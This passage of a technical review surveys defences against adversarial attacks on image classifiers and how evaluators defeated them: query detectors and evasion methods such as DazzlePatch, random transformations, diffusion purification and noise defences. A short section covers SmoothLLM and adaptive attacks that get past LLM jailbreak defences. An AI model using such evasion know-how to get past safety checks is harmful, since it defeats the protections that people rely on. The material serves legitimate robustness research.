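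D ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) · M/(1 − α) ),

where δ is the attacker's noise.

This bound is very weak for realistic attacks. In a large picture, the length of the noise is almost always close to β√d. Since K_U is at least as large as K_L, the bound drops noticeably below 100% only when the noise is at least about as long as the distance between two unrelated photographs, which is strong enough to obscure the picture.

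The α in the second theorem is also the chance that two particular pictures match, but a service compares each query with every picture in its history. If that chance were one in a million and the matches were independent, a service with a million stored pictures would flag about 63% of honest queries.

The experiments are better evidence of a trade-off. When Hooda and colleagues varied the thresholds of Blacklight and PIHA, catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and the trade-off got worse as the attacker's noise increased. On ImageNet, both detectors did poorly when β was above 0.01. But stronger noise also made the attacker's gradient estimates worse, so they raised the classifier's error less, which means a detector can slow an attack that it fails to catch.

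### Patterns in a series of queries

An attacker can keep every pair of queries just below the similarity threshold, but still has to send hundreds of related pictures. Li, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from Blacklight's designers) used this fact to build a detector called QPA, described in *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024). QPA uses PIHA's hashes for colour pictures and links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the two are more alike than ordinary pictures usually are. The linked queries form graphs, and QPA scores each graph by adding up the similarities along its links.

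As a hypothetical example, suppose an adapted attack keeps each query's similarity to its nearest predecessor at 0.3, and a few ordinary pictures are equally similar. Five ordinary pictures joined by four links score 1.2, while 200 attack queries joined by 199 links score 59.7. The average similarity is 0.3 in both graphs, so a detector using the average could not tell them apart.

QPA uses a statistical test to pick out graphs with unusually high scores. A neural network trained on the graphs of known attacks then decides which of these are attacks. Without this second step, the average false-alarm rate in one test rose from zero to 5.29%.

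Li and colleagues tested QPA with the six attacks that Feng and colleagues had adapted. Averaged over four image datasets, the attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time against QPA and 77.63% against Blacklight. Li and colleagues tested PIHA only on the three colour datasets, where the attacks succeeded 87.72% of the time on average. On ImageNet, none of the six succeeded against QPA. In one NES attack, every query stayed below the threshold for pairwise similarity, but the graph's score kept rising until QPA detected the attack.

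QPA also raised fewer false alarms on similar pictures. Li and colleagues sent the frames of 100 videos of faces as separate queries. Blacklight flagged 31.68% of them, PIHA 23.66% and QPA 0.23%.

QPA detects attacks later because it needs enough queries to form a pattern. It examines only graphs with more than 15 queries, and on average it first detected an attack after about 20, compared with about 5 for Blacklight and PIHA. The adapted Square Attack still succeeded on 20% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Li and colleagues explain that some pictures can be attacked successfully with fewer than ten queries.

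Park, McLaughlin and Alouani proposed GWAD in 2025. According to Ali, Azad and colleagues in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, GWAD subtracts each query from the next and measures the cosine of the angle between successive differences. A classifier then decides whether a histogram of these cosines looks like an attack.

A gradient estimate made by NES shows why the histogram can reveal an attack. The attacker sends x + σu₁, x − σu₁, x + σu₂, x − σu₂ and so on. The first two differences between consecutive queries are −2σu₁ and σ(u₁ + u₂). Random vectors in a large picture are nearly at right angles and nearly equal in length, so the cosine between these differences is close to −1/√2, or about −0.71. Every later pair of consecutive differences within the estimate gives nearly the same value. Unrelated photographs should give more varied cosines.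 Other attacks leave different patterns, so the classifier has to recognise each of them.

### Answering with an old result

QPA rejects suspicious queries, and the attacker can learn something from each rejection. In AdvQDet, the service answers a suspicious query with the stored result of the most similar earlier query. The attacker then learns nothing new, and a customer who sends the same picture twice gets the same result.

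*AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) returned to comparing encodings, but with a much more capable encoder than the one from 2019. It adapted CLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with captions, by training a small set of extra inputs that accompany every picture. Half of the training objective pulls together the encodings of two altered versions of the same picture, such as two crops. The other half does the same after white-box attacks have perturbed both versions, which is meant to stop an attacker from fooling the encoder itself with a small perturbation.

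In tests with seven attacks on five image datasets, AdvQDet detected an average of 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five. Wang and colleagues report that it outperformed the best earlier detector by more than 48 percentage points and withstood three kinds of adaptive attack, one of which targeted CLIP.

### Attacks on the newer detectors

Ali and colleagues set out to test claims that OARS never succeeds against QPA, GWAD or AdvQDet. The QPA paper makes this claim only for ImageNet. Ali and colleagues confirmed the claim for AdvQDet with the OARS version of Square Attack, which succeeded on no images. AdvQDet caught the attack within three queries and kept catching it. An attacker cannot learn how different queries must be to avoid detection if the detector catches almost all of them.

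They then designed a new attack, DazzlePatch, using their knowledge of how AdvQDet works. The perturbation budget limits only the finished adversarial example, so the pictures sent during the search can differ much more from each other. DazzlePatch surrounds the part of the picture under attack with unrelated photographs, so the encoder treats successive queries as different pictures. When random noise replaced the photographs, AdvQDet caught 99.57% of the queries and only 5% of the attacks succeeded.

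The table gives success rates against AdvQDet on 200 ImageNet images, with at most 700 queries per run. The version of Square Attack used for comparison changes many squares at once. Each row also counts the images that were successfully attacked in earlier runs, under the assumption that the service clears its history before each new run.

| Perturbation budget | Runs so far | Square Attack | DazzlePatch |
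|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 14.0% | 21.0% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 24.5% | 39.0% |
| Raised to 0.07 | 16 | 31.0% | 54.0% |
| Raised to 0.09 | 22 | 49.0% | 75.5% |

A single run of DazzlePatch within the budget that Wang and colleagues used therefore fails on 79% of pictures. Reaching the 75.5% success rate takes up to 15,400 queries per picture and a perturbation almost twice as large, and the table does not separate the effect of the larger budget from the effect of the extra attempts. Some of the successes may also have little to do with the detector. Ordinary Square Attack, which changes one square at a time, fooled the classifier on 4.5% of pictures, each time with its first query, when the detector had no history to compare it with. AdvQDet nevertheless caught far fewer of DazzlePatch's queries, 40.55% in the first run compared with 99.71% for Square Attack.

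Existing attacks worked against the other two detectors. Li and colleagues had tested QPA mostly with Euclidean budgets, and when Ali and colleagues also used a Euclidean budget, Square Attack succeeded on only 1% of pictures. With a maximum-norm budget of 0.05, it succeeded on 32.5% in a single run, although QPA caught 98.1% of its queries. The attack probably succeeded because it is fast. In its designers' tests on an undefended ResNet-50, it needed a median of only 11 queries, fewer than QPA needs before it examines a graph. When Ali and colleagues changed many squares at once, the success rate in a single run rose to 59.5%. DazzlePatch succeeded less often, on 34.5% of pictures, but QPA caught only 2.63% of its queries.

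Against GWAD, the ordinary Square Attack succeeded on more than 99% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with a maximum-norm budget of 0.05 and up to 8,000 queries. GWAD detected only 0.7% of the queries, even though Ali and colleagues had filled its history before the attack began. Most of these perturbations exceeded the Euclidean limit that GWAD's designers had set, which was one-tenth of the original picture's norm. With a maximum-norm budget of 0.01, the attack succeeded within that Euclidean limit on 63.7% of pictures. GWAD's designers had not tested it against maximum-norm attacks, and Ali and colleagues found little evidence that its classifier recognises attacks it was not trained on.

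Ali and colleagues also measured AdvQDet's false alarms on German traffic signs, which look much alike. They used two similarity thresholds and counted how often a picture of one sign triggered an alarm because it resembled a picture of a different sign.

| Traffic sign | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| Turn right ahead | 68.1% | 6.7% |
| Speed limit 30 | 90.7% | 31.8% |
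| Speed limit 80 | 99.5% | 72.6% |

A false alarm is worse in AdvQDet than in a detector that rejects the query, because the customer receives the stored answer for another picture and has no way of knowing. For example, someone who sends a photograph of an 80 speed limit sign may be told the limit is 30.

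## 2019–2026: random and generative transformations of images and prompts

By 2018, white-box attackers could defeat almost any single input transformation by averaging gradients over its random draws and replacing its non-differentiable steps with smooth approximations. Defenders responded by combining dozens of transformations, and later by reconstructing images with far better image generators. A related method, which takes a vote among the model's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input, became a defence for language models.

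### A barrage of weak defences

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, collected 25 image transformations, including JPEG compression, added noise, a whirlpool distortion, shifts in colour and contrast, and crops enlarged to full size. For each incoming image, their defence (BaRT) selects up to ten of these and applies them in random order, each with random settings. Raff and colleagues could defeat every transformation on its own, but expected no single perturbation to survive so many combinations.

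The following ImageNet results come from NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*. The attackers had white-box access and knew the defence. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model ranks the correct label first, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its first five.

| Network | Top-1, clean pictures | Top-1, under attack | Top-5, under attack |
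|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3, adversarial training | 78% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50, no defence | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, BaRT with 5 transformations | 65% | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50, BaRT with 10 transformations | 65% | 36% | 57% |

Raff and colleagues claimed up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work (36% versus 1.5%). The ratio is large mainly because the adversarially trained network did so badly. The advantage is about tenfold in top-5 accuracy. The two networks also have different architectures. BaRT lowered accuracy on clean images by 11 percentage points.

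Running all the attacks took almost a year of computing time on one NVIDIA DGX machine. NVIDIA considered this an advantage of the defence, but the computing time required also limited how thoroughly anyone could test BaRT.

To find out why the attacks failed, Raff and colleagues compared the gradients at successive steps of a 40-step attack. The average absolute cosine between them was 0.28 without a defence and 0.016 with ten transformations. They took this as evidence that no perturbation could work against every combination of transformations. But two random directions in a 224 by 224 pixel image have an average absolute cosine of only 0.002, so the gradients were still partly aligned. If their errors were independent, each gradient had a cosine of about 0.13 with the direction they shared. The NES attack had succeeded with gradient estimates whose cosine with the true gradient was about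 0.01, by taking hundreds of steps, so the attack on BaRT may have stopped too early.

### Better gradients

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found a second problem. Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation, then used the network's gradient in the attack. Each output pixel of such a network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network cannot imitate a crop, which can move pixels much further.

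The official code was not public, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They allowed each value to change by up to 16/255, or about 0.063. The table gives accuracy after 40 attack steps.

| Gradient the attacker used | 26 transformations | Only the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks | 52.3% | 65.3% |
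| Pretending the transformations did nothing | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients wherever they exist | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The imitation networks did worse than no imitation. The 25.2% figure is probably still too high, because the attack was short and had to use imitations of the transformations that have no gradient.

To test the general idea fairly, Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest random defence they could. They chose from 33 differentiable transformations and used an automated search to find the settings that best resisted attack. On Imagenette, this defence kept 70.8% accuracy under a standard attack that averages gradients over random draws, but only 6.3% under their own attack.

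The improvement came from reducing noise in the gradient. Under simplifying assumptions, the error of a search that follows noisy gradients for T steps is of the order of

1/T + σ/√T,

where σ measures how much the gradient varies between draws. When the second term dominates, halving σ lets the attacker reach the same error in a quarter of the steps. Sitawarin and colleagues averaged the classifier's raw scores over the draws before computing the margin. They also gave more weight to the parts of the gradient that pass through the network's shortcuts between layers, and combined several running totals of past gradients. With the running totals alone, accuracy fell to 23%, and with the other two changes alone, to 51%. Even the full attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off.

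The next table compares their defence with an adversarially trained network. The budget was 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |
| Random transformations | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| Both | 88.8% | 8.7% | 80.7% | 41.3% |

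Adversarial training now does much better than the random transformations, the reverse of the original claim. Combining the two methods helped little on Imagenette, probably because Sitawarin and colleagues had enough compute for only 50 attack steps per training example. On CIFAR-10, the random transformations still gave some protection, since the stronger attack reduced accuracy only from 33.8% to 29.9%.

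These attackers all had white-box access. Sitawarin and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that ends with the query-based Square Attack, against their defence on Imagenette. When they counted a picture as broken if the classifier got it wrong even once, accuracy was 78.0% after the first three attacks and 77.3% after Square Attack. This small drop may mean that random transformations considerably hinder Square Attack's random search, although the attack ran only on the pictures that the other attacks had failed to break, and nobody had adapted it to scores that change from query to query.

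How to count a success is itself a problem, because a picture may fool a random defence on one try and not on the next. *Stochastic Security* (2020) recommends judging the average score over all random draws,

F(x) = E[f(T(x))],

where T is the random transformation and f the classifier. It warns that evaluators must average enough draws to estimate F accurately before they declare an attack successful. This is the right test for a defence that really does average its answers. If a service uses one draw per query and allows repeat submissions, the test is too lenient. An adversarial example that works 20% of the time will work at least once in ten tries with a probability of 89%.

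### Learning to ignore the randomness

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason to include it. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tried to explain why in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022).

Gao and colleagues first showed that many random defences were not random enough to stop even an ordinary attack. The 2018 attack on random resizing and padding had averaged 30 gradients at each of 1,000 steps. They succeeded on every picture with 200 steps and one gradient per step. Against Guo's transformations, they succeeded 99% of the time with 1,000 gradients instead of 30,000. An attack that takes many small steps gets a new random draw at each step, so it averages over the draws even with one gradient per step.

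More randomness creates a different difficulty. A classifier trained on ordinary pictures makes many mistakes on heavily altered ones, so the defender trains it on transformed pictures until it learns to ignore the changes. Let F be the classifier and t_θ the transformation with random settings θ. The classifier is invariant to the transformation if

F(t_θ(x)) = F(x) for every θ and every input x.

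If this holds exactly, the defence has no effect, because the defended classifier gives the same answer as the undefended one on every input, including adversarial examples.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the argument with inputs that are single numbers. Half come from a normal distribution centred on −1 and half from one centred on +1, both with variance 1. The classifier guesses the class from the input's sign, and the attacker can move an input by up to 1. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance 1 to the input before classification. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

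| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack failure rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Classifier retrained on the new inputs | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Retrained, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Adding the random number seems to make the classifier more robust, because a larger share of its correct answers survive attack. Retraining moves the decision boundary from 0 to 1, which cancels the average shift, and voting cancels the remaining randomness. Both steps recover clean accuracy and reduce the apparent robustness, and together they restore the original classifier.

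The classifier gets exactly half of the attacked inputs right throughout. The defence made it misclassify inputs that an attacker could have made it misclassify anyway, and the attack failure rate excludes those inputs. With a smaller attack that can move inputs by only 0.5, adding the random number raises the attack failure rate from 82% to 86% but lowers accuracy under attack from 69% to 61%.

Gao and colleagues found the same pattern on photographs. They tested BaRT with up to six transformations on Imagenette, using a white-box attack with a budget of 8/255. Training on transformed pictures brought clean accuracy back above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. They also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to CIFAR-10 pictures. A network trained on ordinary pictures had 12.3% clean accuracy under this noise, and no targeted attack succeeded. Random guessing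 among the ten classes would score 10%, so the attacks failed mainly because the network hardly responded to the picture at all. After training on noisy pictures, the network had 71.1% clean accuracy, and 18.1% of targeted attacks succeeded.

### Where the argument stops

The 18.1% also shows that some protection remained. After training, the success rate was 63.1% with weaker noise of 0.12 and 12.3% with stronger noise of 1.0, though the stronger noise lowered clean accuracy to 56.7%. Networks trained on noise can keep some robustness, and a defender can prove a minimum amount for a given picture by using randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies. Gao and colleagues make an exception for these proofs.

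The definition of invariance covers every possible input, but training on transformed photographs encourages invariance only for ordinary photographs. A transformation that replaced any picture with the nearest genuine photograph would preserve the classifier's answers on genuine photographs and change its answers on adversarial examples, which is what a defender wants. Gao and colleagues allow for this possibility when they suggest that future defences should cause variation only on adversarial inputs. Their theorem applies to the example with single numbers. It explains BaRT's failure well, but it does not prove that every random transformation must fail.

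Kou, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Transformation-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier*, classified many randomly altered copies of a picture, then trained a second, small classifier on the whole distribution of scores instead of counting votes. Compared with voting, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.4 percentage points for clean pictures and 3.6 for adversarial ones, apparently avoiding the trade-off. However, the adversarial pictures were ones that had already fooled the undefended network, so the gains do not show how the defence would perform if an attacker optimised against the transformation and the second classifier together.

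Gao and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the possible transformations. They accept that random transformations hinder an attacker with few queries, because the randomness adds noise to the search. But such an attacker may be able to work out which transformations the service uses, then average over them on a local copy. In their accompanying post, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), they report finding no evidence that these defences work against white-box attackers.

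### Diffusion purification

The imaginary transformation that returns the nearest genuine photograph has a real approximation. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove noise from pictures. It creates a new picture by starting with pure noise and cleaning it in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model to clean incoming pictures before classification, and called the defence DiffPure. It first turns the incoming picture x into

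√α · x + √(1 − α) · z,

where z is random normal noise and α is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller α means more noise. DiffPure then runs the diffusion model backwards from this noise level to zero and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The classifier needs no retraining.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial pictures closer together. They also derive a limit on the damage. If a is the attacker's perturbation and d the number of values in the picture, then with high probability the distance between the purified picture and the clean original is at most

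‖a‖ + √(1/α − 1) · C + a term that depends on the diffusion model,

where C is slightly more than √(2d). The last two terms grow with the noise, so the defender wants enough noise to hide the perturbation but not so much that it destroys the subject of the picture.

Neither result guarantees that DiffPure removes the perturbation. The upper bound on the distance after purification is never smaller than ‖a‖, the distance before purification. If α is 0.9 and the attacker changes each value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, ‖a‖ is about 3.5 on the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models normally use, while the bound's second term alone is about 26.

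The same example shows why adding noise does not by itself erase the perturbation. The noise in each value has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the size of the change that remains there. But the changes add up over 3,072 values, so the picture has moved by about ten standard deviations of the noise along the direction of the perturbation. The defence therefore depends on the diffusion model removing the perturbation along with the noise, and an adaptive attacker can look for perturbations that the model will keep.

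A white-box attacker of DiffPure needs the gradient of the whole process, including dozens of cleaning steps. Storing every step takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recalculates the intermediate images working backwards. Its gradient is accurate only if the numerical errors are small. In their tests, DiffPure beat adversarial training by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet.

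Better attacks reduced these figures. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, was 70.64% under the adjoint attack and 46.88% under DiffAttack's own gradient-based attack. The best purification defences without diffusion models had reported about 65%. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) examined how researchers tested these defences and recommended a more reliable procedure. *ADBM* (2024) judged that the adaptive evaluations of DiffPure were still insufficient and built another white-box attack. In *DiffBreak* (2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu attributed much of the remaining apparent robustness to incorrect gradients and to tests that purified each adversarial example only once.

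Gao and colleagues placed DiffPure among the defences their argument describes, because the added noise disturbs the classifier and the cleaning restores its accuracy. The protection could range from none, if the cleaning reproduced the perturbed image exactly, to complete, if it recovered the clean original. An undefended network has practically no accuracy left under a white-box attack of this size, so DiffPure's accuracy of 46.88% suggests that it removes part of the perturbation.

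These attackers had the parameters of both the diffusion model and the classifier, so their results do not show how many queries a black-box attacker would need. The random noise would vary the scores such an attacker receives, which should slow the search. But 46.88% is not a guaranteed minimum under query attacks, because these attacks do not depend on a gradient that is difficult to compute correctly. DiffPure also requires the service to run the diffusion model dozens of times for each picture. *ADBM* found that DDIM, a method of removing noise, could use fewer steps with only a slight loss of clean accuracy and little change in robustness.

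### Voting over altered prompts

Language models have a comparable problem with jailbreaks, prompts that lead a model to give answers it was trained to refuse. In 2023, Robey, Wong and colleagues proposed a defence called SmoothLLM. It makes several copies of an incoming prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and sends them all to the model. It then checks whether each answer is safe and returns one that matches the majority verdict, counting a tie as safe.

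If each of N copies independently produces a safe answer with probability p, the probability that the vote comes out safe is

Σ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ,

with the sum running over k from N/2 (rounded up) to N. C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N. With ten copies and p = 0.7, at least five are safe with probability 0.95. If p is only a lower limit, the formula gives a lower limit too.

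SmoothLLM alters each copy separately, so the copies are independent. Robey and colleagues' derivation of p relies on an assumption that is harder to justify, that a jailbreak stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. If a harmful prompt survives such changes, p falls and the vote favours the attacker. With ten copies and p = 0.3, the probability of a safe result is 0.15, and doubling the number of copies reduces it to 0.05.

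The trade-off that Gao and colleagues described for images may apply here too. Honest users need the model to understand prompts with altered characters, but a model that does this well may also understand harmful prompts altered in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks against twelve other defences for language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

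## 2019–2024: adding random noise to every query

The simplest random transformation adds a little fresh noise to each incoming image, which the model then classifies once. White-box attackers can average out this noise, but an attacker who relies on queries has to compare the scores of nearly identical images, and even faint noise can hide the difference between those scores.

Byun, Go and Kim tested this idea experimentally and called it small noise defence (SND). Qin, Fan and colleagues added a theory in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) and called their version random noise defence (RND). According to *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2024), the two methods are identical. For a picture x, the service returns the scores of x + νv, where the values in v are drawn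 from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The service draws a new v for every query. At a noise strength of ν = 0.02, a typical pixel value changes by about five levels on a scale of 0 to 255. This noise lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures from 74.9% to 73.0%.

### Noise and signal in a comparison

Let f be the margin and g its gradient at the current picture x. Without a defence, an attacker who queries x and x + μu, where u is a random direction and μ a small step, sees the margin change by about μ g·u. With the defence, both queries carry their own noise, and the attacker sees

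f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂) ≈ μ g·u + ν g·v₁ − ν g·v₂.

The first term is the signal, which has variance μ²‖g‖² over random directions. The other two are noise, with variance ν²‖g‖² each. The length of the gradient cancels, so

noise variance / signal variance = 2ν²/μ².

With ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.01, the ratio is 8. If the gradient has length 1, the step typically changes the margin by 0.01, while the noise typically changes the comparison by 0.028.

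An attacker can send both pictures M times and average the answers, which divides the ratio by M. For a ratio r, the comparison points the wrong way with probability (1/π) arctan √r. (Nguyen and colleagues prove a result of the same form.)

| Repeats of each query | Noise variance / signal variance | Chance of a wrong comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 39% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 23% |
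| 100 | 0.08 | 9% |

A coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time, so even without repeats the attacker still learns something from each comparison.

The attacker can also take a longer step. Making the step, μ, ten times as long divides the ratio by 100, as 100 repeats would, but needs no extra queries. Qin and colleagues found that NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10 when the attacker's step and the defender's noise were both 0.01. They criticised earlier work for ignoring this option and so overestimating how well small noise defends a model.

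Longer steps can weaken an attack, because the margin is approximately linear only near x. When Qin and colleagues raised μ from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, the failure rate of NES rose from 5.1% to 22.8%, and that of the bandit attack from 5.0% to 25.7%. Nguyen and colleagues varied the step size against a noise-defended VGG19 on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries per image. The network's accuracy under NES was 93.4% at μ = 0.001, 88.0% at 0.1 and 93.6% at 0.2, so the attack worked best with an intermediate step.

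Qin and colleagues' theory is less informative than this ratio. They prove an upper limit on the attacker's remaining error, and the limit rises with ν/μ. But the error can be low even when its upper limit is high, so a defender needs a lower limit, as Fu and colleagues point out. The same problem affects Qin and colleagues' theoretical argument that averaging gives an attacker only limited help.

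### What repeated queries achieved

Bokobza and Mirsky tested averaging against both noise defences. They allowed 10,000 queries per picture without repeats and 10,000 × M when each query was sent M times, so an attack that sent each query ten times could use up to 100,000. At Google's 2019 price of $1.50 per thousand, that would cost at most $150 per picture.

The table gives attack failure rates with no repeats and with ten repeats. ZO-SignSGD is closely related to NES, and SignHunter estimates only the sign of each gradient value. Bokobza and Mirsky describe the noise in their version of RND as uniform, although Qin and colleagues used normally distributed noise.

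| Attack | RND, CIFAR-10 | SND, CIFAR-10 | RND, ImageNet | SND, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0.011 → 0 | 0.0001 → 0 | 0.090 → 0 | 0.075 → 0 |
| ZO-SignSGD | 0.068 → 0 | 0.005 → 0 | 0.556 → 0.194 | 0.253 → 0.079 |
| Bandit | 0.329 → 0.252 | 0.465 → 0.352 | 0.493 → 0.392 | 0.531 → 0.412 |
| Square Attack | 0.136 → 0.022 | 0.136 → 0 | 0.227 → 0.038 | 0.101 → 0 |
| SignHunter | 0.306 → 0.011 | 0.204 → 0 | 0.532 → 0.162 | 0.379 → 0.153 |
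| Parsimonious Attack (ECO) | 0.634 → 0.341 | 0.554 → 0.103 | 0.602 → 0.126 | 0.430 → 0.081 |
| SimBA | 0.597 → 0.586 | 0.410 → 0.818 | 0.797 → 0.796 | 0.870 → 0.864 |

Averaging over five repeats of each query was often sufficient. Against RND on ImageNet, it cut Square Attack's failure rate from 0.227 to 0.064, and five more repeats lowered it only to 0.038. Averaging had little effect on counter-samples, Bokobza and Mirsky's own defence.

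SimBA hardly benefited at all, and the ratio suggests why. SimBA moves the picture by 0.2 along one direction out of 150,528, so the signal variance is only 0.04/150,528 times ‖g‖². With ν = 0.02, the noise variance is about 3,000 times larger, and after ten repeats it is still 300 times larger. Nearly every comparison is a coin toss either way. On CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 values, the ratio starts at about 61, so averaging should help more. In Qin and colleagues' tests, ten repeats reduced SimBA's failure rate from 0.650 to 0.396 on CIFAR-10 but only from 0.891 to 0.869 on ImageNet. Bokobza and Mirsky did not find this difference. (Their 0.410 for SimBA against SND looks like a mistake, since another of their tables gives 0.843 for the same test.)

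Qin and colleagues also kept the total at 10,000 queries, so repeating queries left an attacker with fewer steps. Even then, ten repeats reduced Square Attack's failure rate from 0.301 to 0.121 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.353 to 0.171 on ImageNet. Square Attack accepts or rejects each change after a single comparison, so using several queries to make that comparison more reliable helps more than taking extra steps.

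Repeats are a worse investment for NES, which averages over many directions anyway. With a noise ratio r, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is roughly

√(m / (m + d(1 + r))),

where m is the number of directions and d the number of values in the picture. With r = 8, the attacker needs about nine times as many directions as without the defence. If the attacker repeats every query ten times, r falls to 0.8 and 1.8 times as many directions are enough, but each costs ten times as much, so the total is 18 times the original. It is cheaper to spend the extra queries on new directions. Nguyen and colleagues' results fit this. With 1,000 queries in total, NES left a noise-defended VGG19 with 89.5% accuracy without repeats and 94.4% with ten. In Qin and colleagues' tests with a fixed total, ten repeats made NES slightly worse on ImageNet and slightly better on CIFAR-10.

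Bokobza and Mirsky also tested NES with larger steps. Multiplying the step by ten raised its failure rate against RND on ImageNet from 0.038 to 0.545. This step is the distance the picture moves after each gradient estimate. They did not increase μ, the distance between the pictures that the attack compares, so their test provides little evidence about an attacker who increases μ to overcome the noise.

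### Training a network to tolerate more noise

A defender can counter longer steps by adding more noise, as long as the classifier can still recognise the pictures. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on noisy pictures and then raised ν from 0.02 to 0.05, which multiplies the ratio by 6.25. They also added the stronger noise to adversarially trained networks, which tolerate it well. For each attack, they chose the most successful step size and number of repeats (up to ten). The figures under the two attacks are failure rates.

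| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | NES | Square Attack | ImageNet, clean accuracy | NES | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.60% | 0.010 | 0.020 | 74.90% | 0 | 0 |
| Noise, ν = 0.02 | 93.60% | 0.050 | 0.116 | 73.00% | 0.245 | 0.101 |
| Fine-tuning and noise, ν = 0.05 | 92.40% | 0.516 | 0.378 | 71.15% | 0.421 | 0.146 |
| Adversarial training | 89.48% | 0.807 | 0.499 | 61.60% | 0.724 | 0.159 |
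| Adversarial training and noise, ν = 0.05 | 87.40% | 0.842 | 0.730 | 58.15% | 0.864 | 0.386 |

Noise alone did little against Square Attack. Combined with adversarial training, it raised the attack's failure rate by about 23 percentage points on both datasets. An adversarially trained network already resists small changes, so the attacker has to make many correct choices to find an adversarial example, and noise makes each choice less reliable. But on ImageNet, the combined defence misclassifies about 17 more clean pictures in every 100 than the undefended network does.

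### Noise inside the network

Nguyen and colleagues add the noise to a network's internal features, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, instead of to the picture. If g_h is the gradient of the margin with respect to those features, the ratio becomes

2ν²‖g_h‖² / (μ²‖g‖²).

The two gradients no longer cancel, so the defender can look for a layer where noise disrupts the attacker's comparisons a lot for a given loss of clean accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues usually chose the penultimate layer. They also found that ‖g_h‖/‖g‖ tends to rise as an image moves towards an adversarial example, so the noise hinders the attacker more as the attack proceeds.

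For a fair comparison, both kinds of noise are set to lower clean accuracy by about the same amount, here roughly two percentage points. The table shows ImageNet accuracy under Square Attack with 10,000 queries and no repeats. ViT and DeiT are vision transformers.

| Network | No defence | Noise in the picture | Noise in the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0% | 17.8% | 22.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 39.8% | 41.5% |
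| ViT | 0% | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| DeiT | 0% | 66.0% | 69.0% |

Feature noise usually did better than picture noise, but seldom by much. Against NES, it did slightly worse on three of the four networks. Its largest advantage was with VGG19 on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under Square Attack was 58.4%, compared with 27.1% for picture noise.

Averaging works against feature noise too. On the same VGG19, Nguyen and colleagues compared 1,000 queries without repeats to 10,000 queries with ten repeats, so the attack took the same number of steps in both cases. Accuracy fell from 61.0% to 23.1% with feature noise and from 30.6% to 3.2% with picture noise. On a ResNet-50, it fell from 54.5% to 21.1% with feature noise and from 52.9% to 13.3% with picture noise.

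Noise can also change labels, unlike defences that alter only the scores. HopSkipJump, for example, moves a picture near the decision boundary by amounts far smaller than noise with ν = 0.02. In Bokobza and Mirsky's tests without repeats, RND raised HopSkipJump's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 0.152 to 0.439, and SignOPT's from 0.024 to 0.852.

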